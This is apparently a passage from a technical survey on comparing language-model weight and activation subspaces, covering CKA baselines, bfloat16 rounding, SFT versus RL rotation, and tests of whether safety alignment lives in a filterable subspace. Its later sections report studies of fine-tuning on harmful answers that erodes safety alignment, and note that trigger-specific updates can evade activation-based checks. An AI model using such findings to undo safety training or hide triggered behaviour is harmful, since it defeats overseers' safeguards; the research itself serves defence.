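Any top-k comparison leaves out the weakest directions. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) finds that their importance depends on whether the model was fine-tuned before they were removed. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* detected no loss on 300 GSM8K problems after removing the weakest 17% of the directions in Qwen3-0.6B's update, which held 1.1% of its energy. However, a mathematics test wouldn't reveal the loss of a rarely used behaviour.

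*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), which compares SFT with reward optimisation, sets out a sensible check of whether the conclusion holds both when k is chosen by a 90% rule and when it is fixed at 1 or 3. Plotting the full curve of overlap against k, with the random baseline k/d beside it, would be better still, as long as the researcher chooses the k for the headline result before seeing the results.

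### Common means and outlier coordinates

Activations often have a large mean. If the activation vectors of two models all consist of the same long vector plus small, unrelated variations, then without centring, the first singular direction of each set points almost exactly along the long vector. The overlap is then near 1 for k = 1 and at least about 0.1 for k = 10, even if everything else differs.

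Subtracting each set's own mean solves this problem. When comparing groups, one can instead subtract the mean they share. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) averages a model's activations for each language, subtracts the average over all languages, and then applies the SVD. This removes the component common to all languages, so the resulting directions describe how the languages differ.

Centring can also hide a real effect. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, centring each set on its own mean removes the change. Researchers should therefore compare the means separately.

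Subtracting a mean doesn't help when a few coordinates are very large on some tokens and normal-sized on others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whereas the largest in Llama-3-8B were 30 to 40. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models without them needed hundreds.

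One shared direction can add at most 1/k to subspace overlap, but it can push CKA almost to 1, as in the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) contrasts it with normalised Bures similarity, which adds up singular values where CKA adds up their squares:

NBS(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / √(‖XXᵀ‖∗ ‖YYᵀ‖∗).

The starred bars denote the sum of the singular values. For the same two directions, this measure gives 100/101, or 0.990, which is about a hundred times further from 1 than the CKA value.

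A simpler remedy is to delete the coordinates that cause the distortion. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) ranks coordinates by variance on unaltered text and removes the top five from both sets before computing CKA. Whitening goes further by rescaling the data so that every direction has the same variance. When both sets are whitened and have the same dimension, CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation, which gives noise as much weight as signal. It therefore makes sense to discard the lowest-variance directions before whitening.

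The choice of similarity measure can reverse a conclusion. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) compared CodeLlama-7B's representations of different programming languages. Python appeared unusually close to the other languages under cosine similarity between token-averaged activations, but CKA on the full set of tokens made it an outlier. The paper attributes the cosine result to Python's compact tokenisation, which is unrelated to what the programs mean.

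Outliers can lower CKA as well as raise it. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a centred set of activations in which a fraction ρ of the points, at most half, stays in place while all the others move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and altered sets approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / mean of ‖x‖²] × √D.

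Here m is the mean of the points that stayed, x runs over all the original points, and D is an estimate of how many dimensions the data effectively use. Centring cancels any shift common to the whole set, so moving one point is equivalent to moving all the others the opposite way. With a single outlier among n points, ρ is 1/n, and CKA typically falls close to zero even though the other points have not moved.

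Davari and colleagues then tested this on a small image classifier. They shifted the activations for one class of images in a direction that kept the classes separate. CKA dropped towards zero, but the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activations with more than 90% accuracy. They could also train the network to produce almost any pattern of CKA values between its layers. The network's accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after they maximised the similarity of all the layers, and 85.4% after they minimised it.

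These were image models, and the researchers chose the changes deliberately. They acknowledge that such shifts may not occur in many applications, and they recommend using several measures instead of abandoning CKA. For a comparison of two language models, it seems reasonable to report CKA with and without the largest coordinates and to check whether a few prompts or tokens determine the result.

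### Changes of basis that preserve the function

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP changes nothing, provided that the rows of its first matrix and the columns of its second move together. Attention heads allow more freedom. Each head's value matrix W_V feeds into its output matrix W_O. Only their product affects the output, and for any invertible matrix R,

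W_O W_V = (W_O R⁻¹)(R W_V).

A change of basis in an attention head's value space, with a compensating change in W_O, can rotate the output directions of W_V even though the head does exactly what it did before. Comparing the product W_O W_V avoids the problem.

A rotation of the whole residual stream can also preserve the function, if every matrix connected to the stream rotates to match and the normalisation steps permit it. The rotated copy would answer every prompt identically. After a random rotation, however, its activation subspaces would overlap with the originals only as much as chance predicts. (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use function-preserving rotations of this kind as an experimental tool.)

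Models trained from different random starting points have no common coordinate system, so principal angles between their residual-stream subspaces mean little until the models' activations are aligned. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a study of BERT and ResNet models in which Procrustes distance generally tracked differences in behaviour better than CKA did. Researchers should fit the rotation on separate prompts, because any two k-dimensional subspaces can be rotated onto each other exactly, and fitting it to the subspaces being compared would guarantee an overlap of 1.

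A fine-tuned model usually needs no alignment with its base, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's coordinates and moves most weights only slightly. Checking this with the cosine between the two full sets of weights takes little compute. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports cosines of at least 0.99 for seven pairs of base and instruct models. Specialised code and mathematics models, which had gone through far more training, had cosines between 0.20 and 0.60 with their bases.

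The check exposed a mix-up in OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model. The main released base checkpoint had a cosine of 0.00 with the SFT checkpoint that seemed to descend from it. The likely parent, a different checkpoint published on a side branch, had a cosine of 0.995. The singular values would not have revealed the error, because the difference between the unrelated checkpoints was about as concentrated in its top direction as the real update was.

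LoRA creates a similar ambiguity within a single update. Since BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix R, infinitely many pairs of factors give the same update. For example, if B has columns b₁ and b₂, it can be replaced by a matrix with columns b₁ + b₂ and b₁ − b₂, as long as A is adjusted to match. The individual columns are therefore arbitrary, but their span does not change. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) therefore compares the column space of B and the row space of A.

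Even B's top singular direction depends on R, so a researcher who wants fewer directions than the full LoRA rank should take them from the SVD of BA. Low precision can interfere with this. In the same paper, rounding added small residuals that raised the measured rank of saved products from a nominal 4 to 16.

Initialisation can also cause overlap. LoRA normally starts with random values in A and zeros in B. Two runs with the same seed start with the same A, so high overlap between the row spaces of their trained A matrices may show only that training changed A little in both runs.

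### Is Euclidean angle the right geometry?

Ordinary angles weight all coordinates equally, so rescaling one coordinate can change them. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. If the first coordinate becomes ten times larger, they become (10, 0) and (10, 1), which are only 5.7 degrees apart. A network could compensate by dividing the corresponding weights in the next matrix by 10, and it would still compute the same function.

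Principal angles depend on the inner product, which can be changed by replacing uᵀv with uᵀGv, where G is a matrix with positive eigenvalues. Choosing G is the difficult part. Computing the new angles then only requires multiplying both bases by the square root of G, making the results orthonormal and continuing as usual.

One option is to weight directions by how much the activations vary along them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that an unweighted comparison of attention heads can mislead because the network doesn't use every subspace equally. It multiplies each head's matrix by the main axes of variation in the activations, scaled by their strength, before comparing heads. The same idea works for an update. If C is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x, the average squared effect of the update is

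mean of ‖ΔW x‖² = ‖ΔW C^½‖².

Suppose an update has strength 10 along one input direction and 1 along a second, orthogonal direction. If typical activations have size 0.01 along the first and 1 along the second, the update's average effects are 0.1 and 1. The first direction therefore ranks higher when we compare inputs of equal Euclidean length, but the second ranks higher when we account for the typical size of activations.

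*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trained linear maps that turn the intermediate activations of GPT-2 Small into predictions. Cutting a full-rank map to rank 64 increased its final-layer error by 54%, but a map trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full-rank map. Very different matrices can do nearly the same job, because they only have to agree on activations that occur, and only in ways that affect the output.

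That last condition suggests weighting directions by their effect on the model's predictions. Let δ be a small change to an activation. The resulting change in the next-token probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Using F as the inner product gives a length of zero to a direction that raises every token's score by the same amount, because the probabilities don't change. Its Euclidean length may be large. (The Fisher discriminant, which *Rewriting or Reweighting?* uses as an alternative direction, is a different tool. It separates two groups of activations after correcting for the variation within each group.)

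Both weightings depend on the choice of prompts, which is a serious drawback. If C and F are computed from ordinary text, an update that responds only to a rare trigger would be nearly invisible, as it would in any comparison of activations. The Euclidean comparison of weights doesn't depend on prompts, so it is probably the better first step for finding unexpected changes. A data-weighted comparison can then show which of those changes matter on known inputs.

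### Building an empirical null

Exceeding the random baseline k/d shows only that two subspaces are more alike than subspaces drawn without regard to any model or data, which is rarely in doubt. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) compared subspaces built from different models' output scores. The subspaces of all pairs of trained models overlapped substantially, and even an untrained model's subspace overlapped with the others slightly more than random subspaces would.

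CKA also needs a better baseline. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated sets of random vectors, each with 200 samples of 8,192 dimensions. This matches the expected value for independent Gaussian data, which is roughly d/(d + n) for n samples of d dimensions. In high dimensions, random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so the diagonal entries, which measure each sample's similarity to itself, dominate both matrices of pairwise similarities. A debiased version of CKA sets these entries to zero and applies a further correction, which reduced the score to 0.001.

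Debiasing removes the statistical artefact, but trained models still have much in common. Tang and colleagues found debiased scores of 0.61 to 0.80 between seven pretrained models with no shared ancestry. The average fell from 0.69 to 0.46 when they replaced the weights with random ones, so architecture and inputs alone account for about two thirds of the average score, and training adds the rest. One Qwen3 base model scored higher with an unrelated Qwen2.5 model (0.685) than with its own instruct version (0.674).

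Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate the chance level by shuffling. They keep one set of activations fixed, randomly reorder the other so that the prompts no longer match, and recompute the score. After K shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

They also rescale the score so that zero is the significance threshold and 1 is still the maximum. If a study reports the best match among all pairs of layers, it has to repeat that search after each shuffle. Two 48-layer models have 2,304 pairs of layers, and the highest of so many scores will be large even by chance. After this correction, most of the previously reported convergence between large models disappeared in global measures such as CKA, although inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close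 neighbours in another.

Shuffling prompts gives a null baseline for CKA and canonical correlation, but not for principal angles between feature-space subspaces. The top directions of a set of activations don't depend on the order of the prompts, so shuffling leaves the overlap unchanged. Weight matrices have no prompts to shuffle. Both comparisons need a null baseline from control models or control directions.

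The control should resemble the real run in everything except the property under study. For a claim about safety training, a control run should start from the same checkpoint and use the same optimiser, number of steps and precision, but train on data with no safety content. Each control goes through the same analysis as the real run, including the choice of k and any search over layers. The formula for p still applies if the real run would be interchangeable with the controls when the property has no effect. With 19 independent controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Seven control models yield 21 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent observations, since many share a model.

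*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* shows how much a control can change the interpretation of subspace overlap. It compares a small Qwen model trained with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs with a control trained on the same pairs, but with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, about the same as guessing. The top-16 output subspaces of their updates overlapped by 0.27, far above chance. Two runs on the real preferences with different seeds overlapped by about the same amount, 0.28, so almost none of the overlap seems to depend on having learned the preferences, at least in this one small model. The control still shared its unswapped pairs with the real run, so it didn't remove everything the two had in common.

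Controls can also strengthen a positive finding. Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90 between directions from separately trained misaligned models. This result is more convincing because it far exceeds an empirical null of 0.11, as well as a chance level of about 0.014.

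## Rotation of weights in released models

Developers of open models often publish checkpoints from several stages of training, so anyone can measure how far each stage rotated a model's top singular subspaces. These comparisons take little compute, but the researcher can't control the data, the learning rate or the number of training steps. Much of the recent work follows *The Path Not Taken*, a November 2025 study in which Zhu and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning (RL) and SFT change different parts of a weight matrix. In the models they examined, RL barely rotated the top subspaces and SFT rotated them much more.

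### Small angles after reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues collected 15 fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, three trained with SFT and twelve with RLVR. They measured angles in three cases. The first was a Qwen3-8B model trained with SFT and then RLVR. The second was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 3,000 steps of RLVR on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. The third was a pair of models that other researchers had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and the other with RLVR, to similar scores in mathematics.

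For each weight matrix, they computed the principal angles between the top-k singular subspaces before and after training, on both the input and the output side. They also measured the normalised spectral shift,

‖σ(W₊) − σ(W₀)‖ / ‖σ(W₀)‖,

where σ(W₀) and σ(W₊) list the singular values before and after training. A shift of 0.01 means that the singular values changed by about 1% overall. RLVR produced small angles across the layers and left the singular values almost identical, while SFT produced larger angles and larger shifts.

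There was a similar gap in the share of individual weights left unchanged, which was 0.6% to 18.8% in the SFT runs and 36% to 92% in the RLVR runs. But sparsity and rotation are separate properties. Changing only the diagonal entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix leaves 99.98% of its weights unchanged, yet the update can still have full rank.

The pattern seen in the mathematics and code models also appeared in models trained with RL for web research, online shopping and software repair. Two preference-trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed it too, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, a variant that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

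### The three-part explanation

Zhu and colleagues first argue that RL limits the size of each step, because it trains on the model's own answers and penalises or clips large changes in output probabilities. Suppose that a step Δ changes these probabilities by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most K. Suppose also that the Fisher matrix F has eigenvalues of at least μ > 0 along the directions in which the weights move, so that moving in any of them affects the output. Since the divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, the length of the step can't exceed about √(2K/μ). By Wedin's bound, a short step turns a top-k subspace only slightly if the spectral gap is wide enough.

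The second part of the explanation is that the pretrained weights steer each step away from the strongest singular directions, where a small move would change the output a lot. The third is that storage in bfloat16 rounds away the smallest changes, so an uneven update looks sparse.

The bound on step size covers only one step, and many small steps can add up to a large rotation. The bound is also weak when μ is close to zero, as μ is for directions that hardly affect the output.

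To test the second part, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from its top-k singular directions and labeled the positions of the largest entries in the rebuilt matrix "principal". RLVR changed fewer of these positions than expected by chance, and more of the positions where the original weight was small. But a large weight needs a larger update before its bfloat16 value changes, so large weights would look untouched even if RL had updated every position equally. The principal positions that did change mostly held small weights, as rounding alone would produce.

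A training experiment gives the second part some independent support. When RLVR updated only the principal half of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights, the model averaged 53.8% on four mathematics benchmarks. Updating only the other half gave 55.4%, and updating all the weights gave 57.4%. Rounding may also have contributed to this result, because principal weights tend to be large.

In the most direct test, Zhu and colleagues scrambled the basis of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base. In layer 25, they applied a function-preserving rotation to the attention module's value and output matrices. In layer 20, they also reordered the attention heads. They then ran RLVR and compared which weight positions changed with those that changed in a run on the unaltered model. Agreement fell to chance level in the two scrambled layers and stayed high in the others.

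They regard this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry steers RL, but the evidence seems weaker. If a rotation R turns W into WR, it also turns the gradient G into GR. Plain gradient descent would therefore make the same update in rotated coordinates, with the same effect on the layer's function, but the changes would be in different entries. Adam wouldn't match exactly because it treats each coordinate separately. The rotation also preserves every singular value and spectral gap. The test shows that the positions of the changes depend on the coordinates, but it doesn't show that the singular directions steer the update. Rotating the trained weights back before comparing them would have distinguished these two explanations.

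### On-policy distillation

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, applied the same measurements to a third kind of training, on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. They trained Qwen3-8B with each method and compared top-512 subspaces by default. They ran the SVDs in 64-bit precision on CPUs because GPU routines can give unstable angles for nearly identical matrices.

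| | SFT | On-policy distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured from | Base model | SFT checkpoint | SFT checkpoint |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Training steps | 5,375 | 299 | 1,023 |
| Weights unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Angles in a representative layer | Above 10° | About 1° | Below 0.5° |
| Normalised spectral shift | Around 10⁻³ | Around 10⁻⁴ | Around 10⁻⁵ |

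Even SFT shifted the singular values by only about a tenth of a percent, so Zhu and colleagues exaggerate when they say that SFT "distorts" the spectrum.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a few directions are enough for training. About 20% of the way through a run, they put the top 16 input directions of the update so far in the columns of a matrix V. From then on they replaced each gradient G with GVVᵀ, which restricts the rest of training to those directions. On-policy distillation still did about as well on competition mathematics, while SFT got worse. The top 16 directions of the distillation update were close to their final positions from the first checkpoint, whereas those of SFT and RLVR settled more gradually.

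This is better evidence about what training needs than a comparison of finished checkpoints, but a random 16-dimensional subspace would be a valuable control. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that LoRA can match full RL training even at rank 1. Perhaps many low-rank restrictions are harmless when a model learns from its own answers. If so, it may not matter which 16 directions are used. The model trained with SFT also had more to learn because it started as a base model.

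### Does update size explain the angles?

The SFT and RLVR runs in the table differ in starting model, learning rate and length as well as method. The starting model is probably not the main reason for the gap. Zhu and colleagues include two RLVR models trained directly from Qwen3-8B-Base, and about 80% of the weights were unchanged in both. In an SFT model from the same base, 0.6% were unchanged. The two 14-billion-parameter models also share a base, with RLVR leaving 68% of the weights unchanged and SFT 19%.

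Update size is a more serious problem, because SFT could move each weight about thirty times as far as RLVR. Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, and the learning rates sum to roughly 0.03 over the SFT run and 0.001 over the RLVR run.

Adding 0.4 to both off-diagonal entries of a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 turns its top direction by 10.9 degrees, while adding 0.016 turns it by 0.46 degrees. These angles are close to those for SFT and RLVR, respectively, but the two updates to this matrix have the same direction and differ only in size. On-policy distillation is also consistent with update size explaining the difference in angles, since both its update and its angles were larger than those of RLVR.

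*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) compared successive checkpoints in 12 public training pipelines. Where RL followed SFT, the RL update was 0.004 to 0.17 times the size of the total update from the base model. This difference in size alone could produce a twentyfold difference in angle.

None of these studies compares angles between updates of equal size. Zhu and colleagues matched the 14-billion-parameter models on mathematics scores instead. Qi and colleagues did control for size, but in a test of performance. They rewrote each update in terms of the original matrix's singular directions:

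P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀.

The diagonal entries of P strengthen or weaken existing singular directions, while the off-diagonal entries connect input directions to different output directions. If the matrix isn't square, part of the update lies outside P. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had helped, removing the diagonal part lowered scores on a set of mathematics benchmarks by at most 4.3 points. In one Qwen3-8B pipeline, it reduced the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random component of the same size reduced it by 15.2. The exception was a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. Changes in the strength of existing directions therefore seem to matter little for most of these gains, but the experiment doesn't show whether SFT rotates the weights more than RL for an update of a given size.

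A simple control would be to scale down each matrix's SFT update until its norm matches that of the RLVR update, then measure the angles again. If SFT still rotated the top subspaces more, the difference would come from the direction of the updates. The 14-billion-parameter models would be a good place to start because they share a base model.

Qi and colleagues found no clean geometric division between SFT and RL, and report that the updates of this same pair are nearly identical in direction and size. That finding would undermine the contrast in *The Path Not Taken*, but it may be an error. Qi and colleagues list the parent as Qwen3-14B, which had already been post-trained, whereas Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base. The base model is the more likely parent, because 68% of the RLVR model's weights exactly match the base model's. Subtracting the wrong parent would add the same large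 difference to both updates and make them look alike.

Activations show the same ordering as weights. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found smaller mean principal angles between activations before and after RLVR than before and after SFT. They also tested a linear approximation, which predicts the fine-tuned model's output scores from the original scores plus their gradient times the change in weights. The divergence between the approximate and actual models was 0.04 to 0.13 for four RLVR models, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two SFT models. (They list one of the SFT models as having 69.5% of its weights unchanged, but Zhu and colleagues report that figure for its RLVR successor and 0.6% for the SFT model.)

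This result also depends on the size of the update. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the update's size, and for small errors the divergence grows with the square of the error. An update 4.5 times as long would therefore have about 400 times the divergence. This is at best a rough guide, because the SFT models are far from linear. But Nguyen and colleagues also saw the approximation start to break down when they prolonged RLVR on hard problems, which suggests that the amount of training matters as well as the method.

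### Hidden changes in bfloat16 weights

The count of unchanged weights depends heavily on the number format. The gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grow with the size of the numbers, so Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if its relative difference is below 0.001, which is smaller than the relative gap between any two neighbouring values. They criticise an earlier method for using a fixed cutoff of 0.00001, which would treat 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal although one is twice the other.

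Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, tracked five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters through RLVR. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its bfloat16 value. For a weight of 0.02, this is about 0.00008, or some 26 steps in the same direction at their learning rate of 0.000003. Standard training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate. These changes are lost permanently only if the developer releases the model in bfloat16 before they are large enough to alter the bfloat16 values.

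Miahi and Belilovsky, like Zhu and colleagues, cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the apparent sparsity largely vanished in 32-bit precision. Zhu and colleagues also removed most of it by raising the learning rate. The figures of 36% to 92% therefore mainly reflect small updates and low-precision storage.

They argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because visible changes occur in similar places in different runs. They compared five RLVR models trained from the same parent on different data. In a middle layer, 55% to 60% of the positions that changed in either run of a pair changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Some of this agreement probably also comes from rounding, since all five runs started with the same small, easily changed weights.

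Rounding also affects preference training. According to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), updating bfloat16 weights directly requires a higher learning rate than updating a 32-bit copy of them, because rounding suppresses small changes. Its experiments include direct preference optimization (DPO) on a small Llama model.

The effect of rounding on principal angles is harder to predict. Rounding away small changes makes the update smaller, which tends to reduce the angles, but rounding the remaining changes up or down adds noise that can increase them.

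### Rotation of the update itself

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the subspace of a rank-16 LoRA update turned between step 5 and later steps of the same run, using an overlap score that doesn't depend on the length of the update. At matched learning rates, the subspace rotated faster in RL than in supervised fine-tuning. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who measured the rotation of a different object.

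Eight Llama and Qwen models were trained on mathematics problems at four learning rates, with the same prompts and batch size for every method. At low learning rates, the update's subspace turned much faster under GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, than under SFT. The gap narrowed at higher learning rates.

To find the cause, they changed SFT into RL one component at a time. Replacing the reference answers with the model's own correct answers made little difference. The faster rotation appeared when they subtracted the average reward for a prompt from each of its answers' rewards.

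Suppose a model writes four answers and two are correct. The answers initially have weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the training signal. Subtracting the mean reward changes these to 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A feature that all four answers share, such as their format, has a total weight of 2 before the subtraction and 0 after it. Liu and colleagues argue that this shared component normally keeps successive updates pointing in similar directions, and that noise has more influence without it. If they are right, at least one geometric difference between SFT and RL comes from how RL computes its rewards, not from learning on the model's own answers.

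### Reasoning gains in one direction

Although an RLVR update can have many directions, one may be enough to reproduce the improvement in reasoning. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, build on a 2025 finding by Cai and colleagues that the update's strongest singular direction gives nearly the full gain. The method replaces the update ΔW with

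‖ΔW‖ u₁v₁ᵀ,

where u₁ and v₁ are its first output and input directions. This gives a single direction the strength of the whole update. If that direction originally held 4% of the energy, for example, the method makes it five times as strong. Ye and colleagues report that it does hold only a small share and would have too little effect without rescaling. The gain is therefore concentrated in one direction only in the sense that an amplified version of that direction can reproduce it.

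Discarding the other directions lowered scores on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, by about four points in four of five models. Scores on general knowledge also fell. The fifth model improved, but its training had also included SFT.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve safety and general knowledge, but amplifying the one direction they kept may also have lowered the scores. One RLVR model scored 77.4 on SafetyBench with its full update and 73.2 with only the amplified direction. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently its starting point, scored 78.3, so adding the amplified direction seems to have made the original model worse. Testing the direction at its original strength would help separate the two explanations.

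### Small angles after preference training

Whatever their cause, the small angles limit what a comparison of dominant subspaces can detect. Zhu and colleagues found that DPO and SimPO, which train a model to favour different answers, barely moved its top subspaces. RLVR improved mathematics scores with similarly small rotations. An angle near zero is therefore not evidence that preference training left a model's behaviour unchanged. A larger angle after SFT also does not show that SFT changed behaviour more, since it may only reflect a higher learning rate and a longer run.

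Decomposing the weight update is a better way to look for such changes because the update's directions don't depend on its size. But this requires the correct parent checkpoint and weights that are precise enough.

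## Controlled comparisons of safety, harmful and harmless fine-tuning

Researchers who run the training themselves, unlike those who compare released models, can keep the starting model fixed and change only the data. Several groups have done this to test whether safety training occupies its own subspace. If it does, a company that lets customers fine-tune its models could block or filter out changes in that subspace without affecting what the customers want the model to learn.

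Some published defences assume that safety can be isolated in a subspace, but Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption and found no such subspace. Other researchers have found a few directions, or a few individual weights, with strong and fairly specific effects on refusal. Most of these results are compatible because the researchers looked for different objects.

### Projecting updates onto the alignment subspace

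Ponkshe and colleagues studied Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B, Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-2 7B. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the top-k output directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled safe or unsafe.

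Next, they projected each fine-tuning update onto the candidate subspace and added only the projected part back to the aligned model. A subspace specific to safety should contain much of the harmful update and little of the maths update. They varied the number of directions in the subspace, k, from 1% to 99% of those available and ran two controls. One used k singular directions drawn at random from the alignment update, regardless of their singular values, and the other used the top directions of a random matrix.

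The energy kept by the projections rose in proportion to k for both kinds of data, and by about the same amount for the alignment subspace and the controls, so neither update favours the strongest alignment directions. The effects on behaviour did differ. The table shows them for projections that keep half of the directions. Maths accuracy is the score on GSM8K after maths training. The harm score is GPT-4o-mini's average rating, from 1 to 5, of the model's responses to harmful requests after harmful training.

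| Model | Maths: before → after full update | Top half kept | Two controls | Harm: before → after full update | Top half kept | Two controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53, 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78, 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64, 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62, 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74, 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53, 1.48 |
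| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23, 0.22 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37, 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25, 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09, 2.15 |

In every model, the top alignment directions recovered more of both effects than the controls did. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any update along these directions strongly affects behaviour, whether it comes from training on mathematics or on harmful answers.

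The amplification doesn't look equal for maths and harm, though. In Llama-2 7B, the top directions recovered 60% of the maths gain, compared with 50% for the controls, and 52% of the increase in harm, compared with 21% to 25% for the controls. The advantage over the controls was also proportionally larger for harm in the two smaller Qwen models, and about the same for both effects in the other two models. This comparison is rough, because the maths differences are only one to three points and sampling error on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems is about one point. Harmful training has to undo part of what alignment did, so it may gain more from access to the same directions. Even if the difference is real, it is far too small for the directions to work as a filter.

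The percentages of directions can also overstate how much of the output space a projection keeps. Llama-2 7B has MLP matrices that map 4,096 numbers to 11,008. If the projection acts on the 11,008 outputs, as the formula implies under the usual storage convention, keeping 99% of the matrix's 4,096 singular directions covers only 37% of the output space. This may explain why the 99% projection left the model's harm score at 3.15, below the 3.41 that the full update produced.

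### Filtering a contaminated mixture

A defender would usually face a single update that combines useful and harmful learning. To imitate this, Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture of 20% harmful answers and 80% maths problems. The mixture produced most of the effect that each kind of data had alone. Llama-2 7B's maths accuracy rose to 0.30, the same as with maths alone, and its harm score rose to 3.08.

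They then removed the top alignment directions from the update. A useful filter would reduce harm while preserving most of the maths gain, but both fell as more directions were removed. Removing alignment directions reduced harm about as fast as removing random directions but reduced maths accuracy faster, so the random filter was slightly better by this test.

These removal results appear only as plots. The tabulated scores for the mixture seem to come from keeping the directions, since they rise with k and their caption describes the parallel projection. These scores don't show selectivity either. When half of the directions were kept in Llama-2 7B, the alignment subspace and the random matrix both gave a maths accuracy of 0.25 and a harm score of 2.15.

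Two further checks make it unlikely that the projections simply damaged the models. In the two smaller Qwen models, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 61–62% and 64–65%, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues also projected ten layers of Qwen-2.5 1.5B one at a time and found no single layer that separated the two kinds of learning.

### Overlap between updates

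A safety subspace could still exist outside the strongest alignment directions. Harmful training and safety training change refusal in opposite ways, so their updates might lie along the same axes but point in opposite directions. Overlap would detect these shared axes because it ignores sign. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the maths, harmful and alignment updates in pairs. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the harmful and alignment updates were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model.

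The shared starting point may explain part of this. The maths and harmful runs start from the aligned model and use the same optimiser settings, while the alignment update starts from the base model and comes from the developer's full training recipe. In the small DPO experiment with swapped preferences, the shared set-up produced almost all of the overlap.

Ponkshe and colleagues also built a purer safety update by fine-tuning base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails. The maths and safety updates were then the closest pair, even though the safe and harmful answers came from the same dataset. A shared starting point can't explain this, because the maths run started where the safety run ended, but the number of directions might. The maths run used five times as many examples as the harmful run, and if its update takes more directions to reach a given share of the energy, its expected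 overlap by chance is higher. A ranking of pairs should use each pair's overlap relative to what chance would give for that pair.

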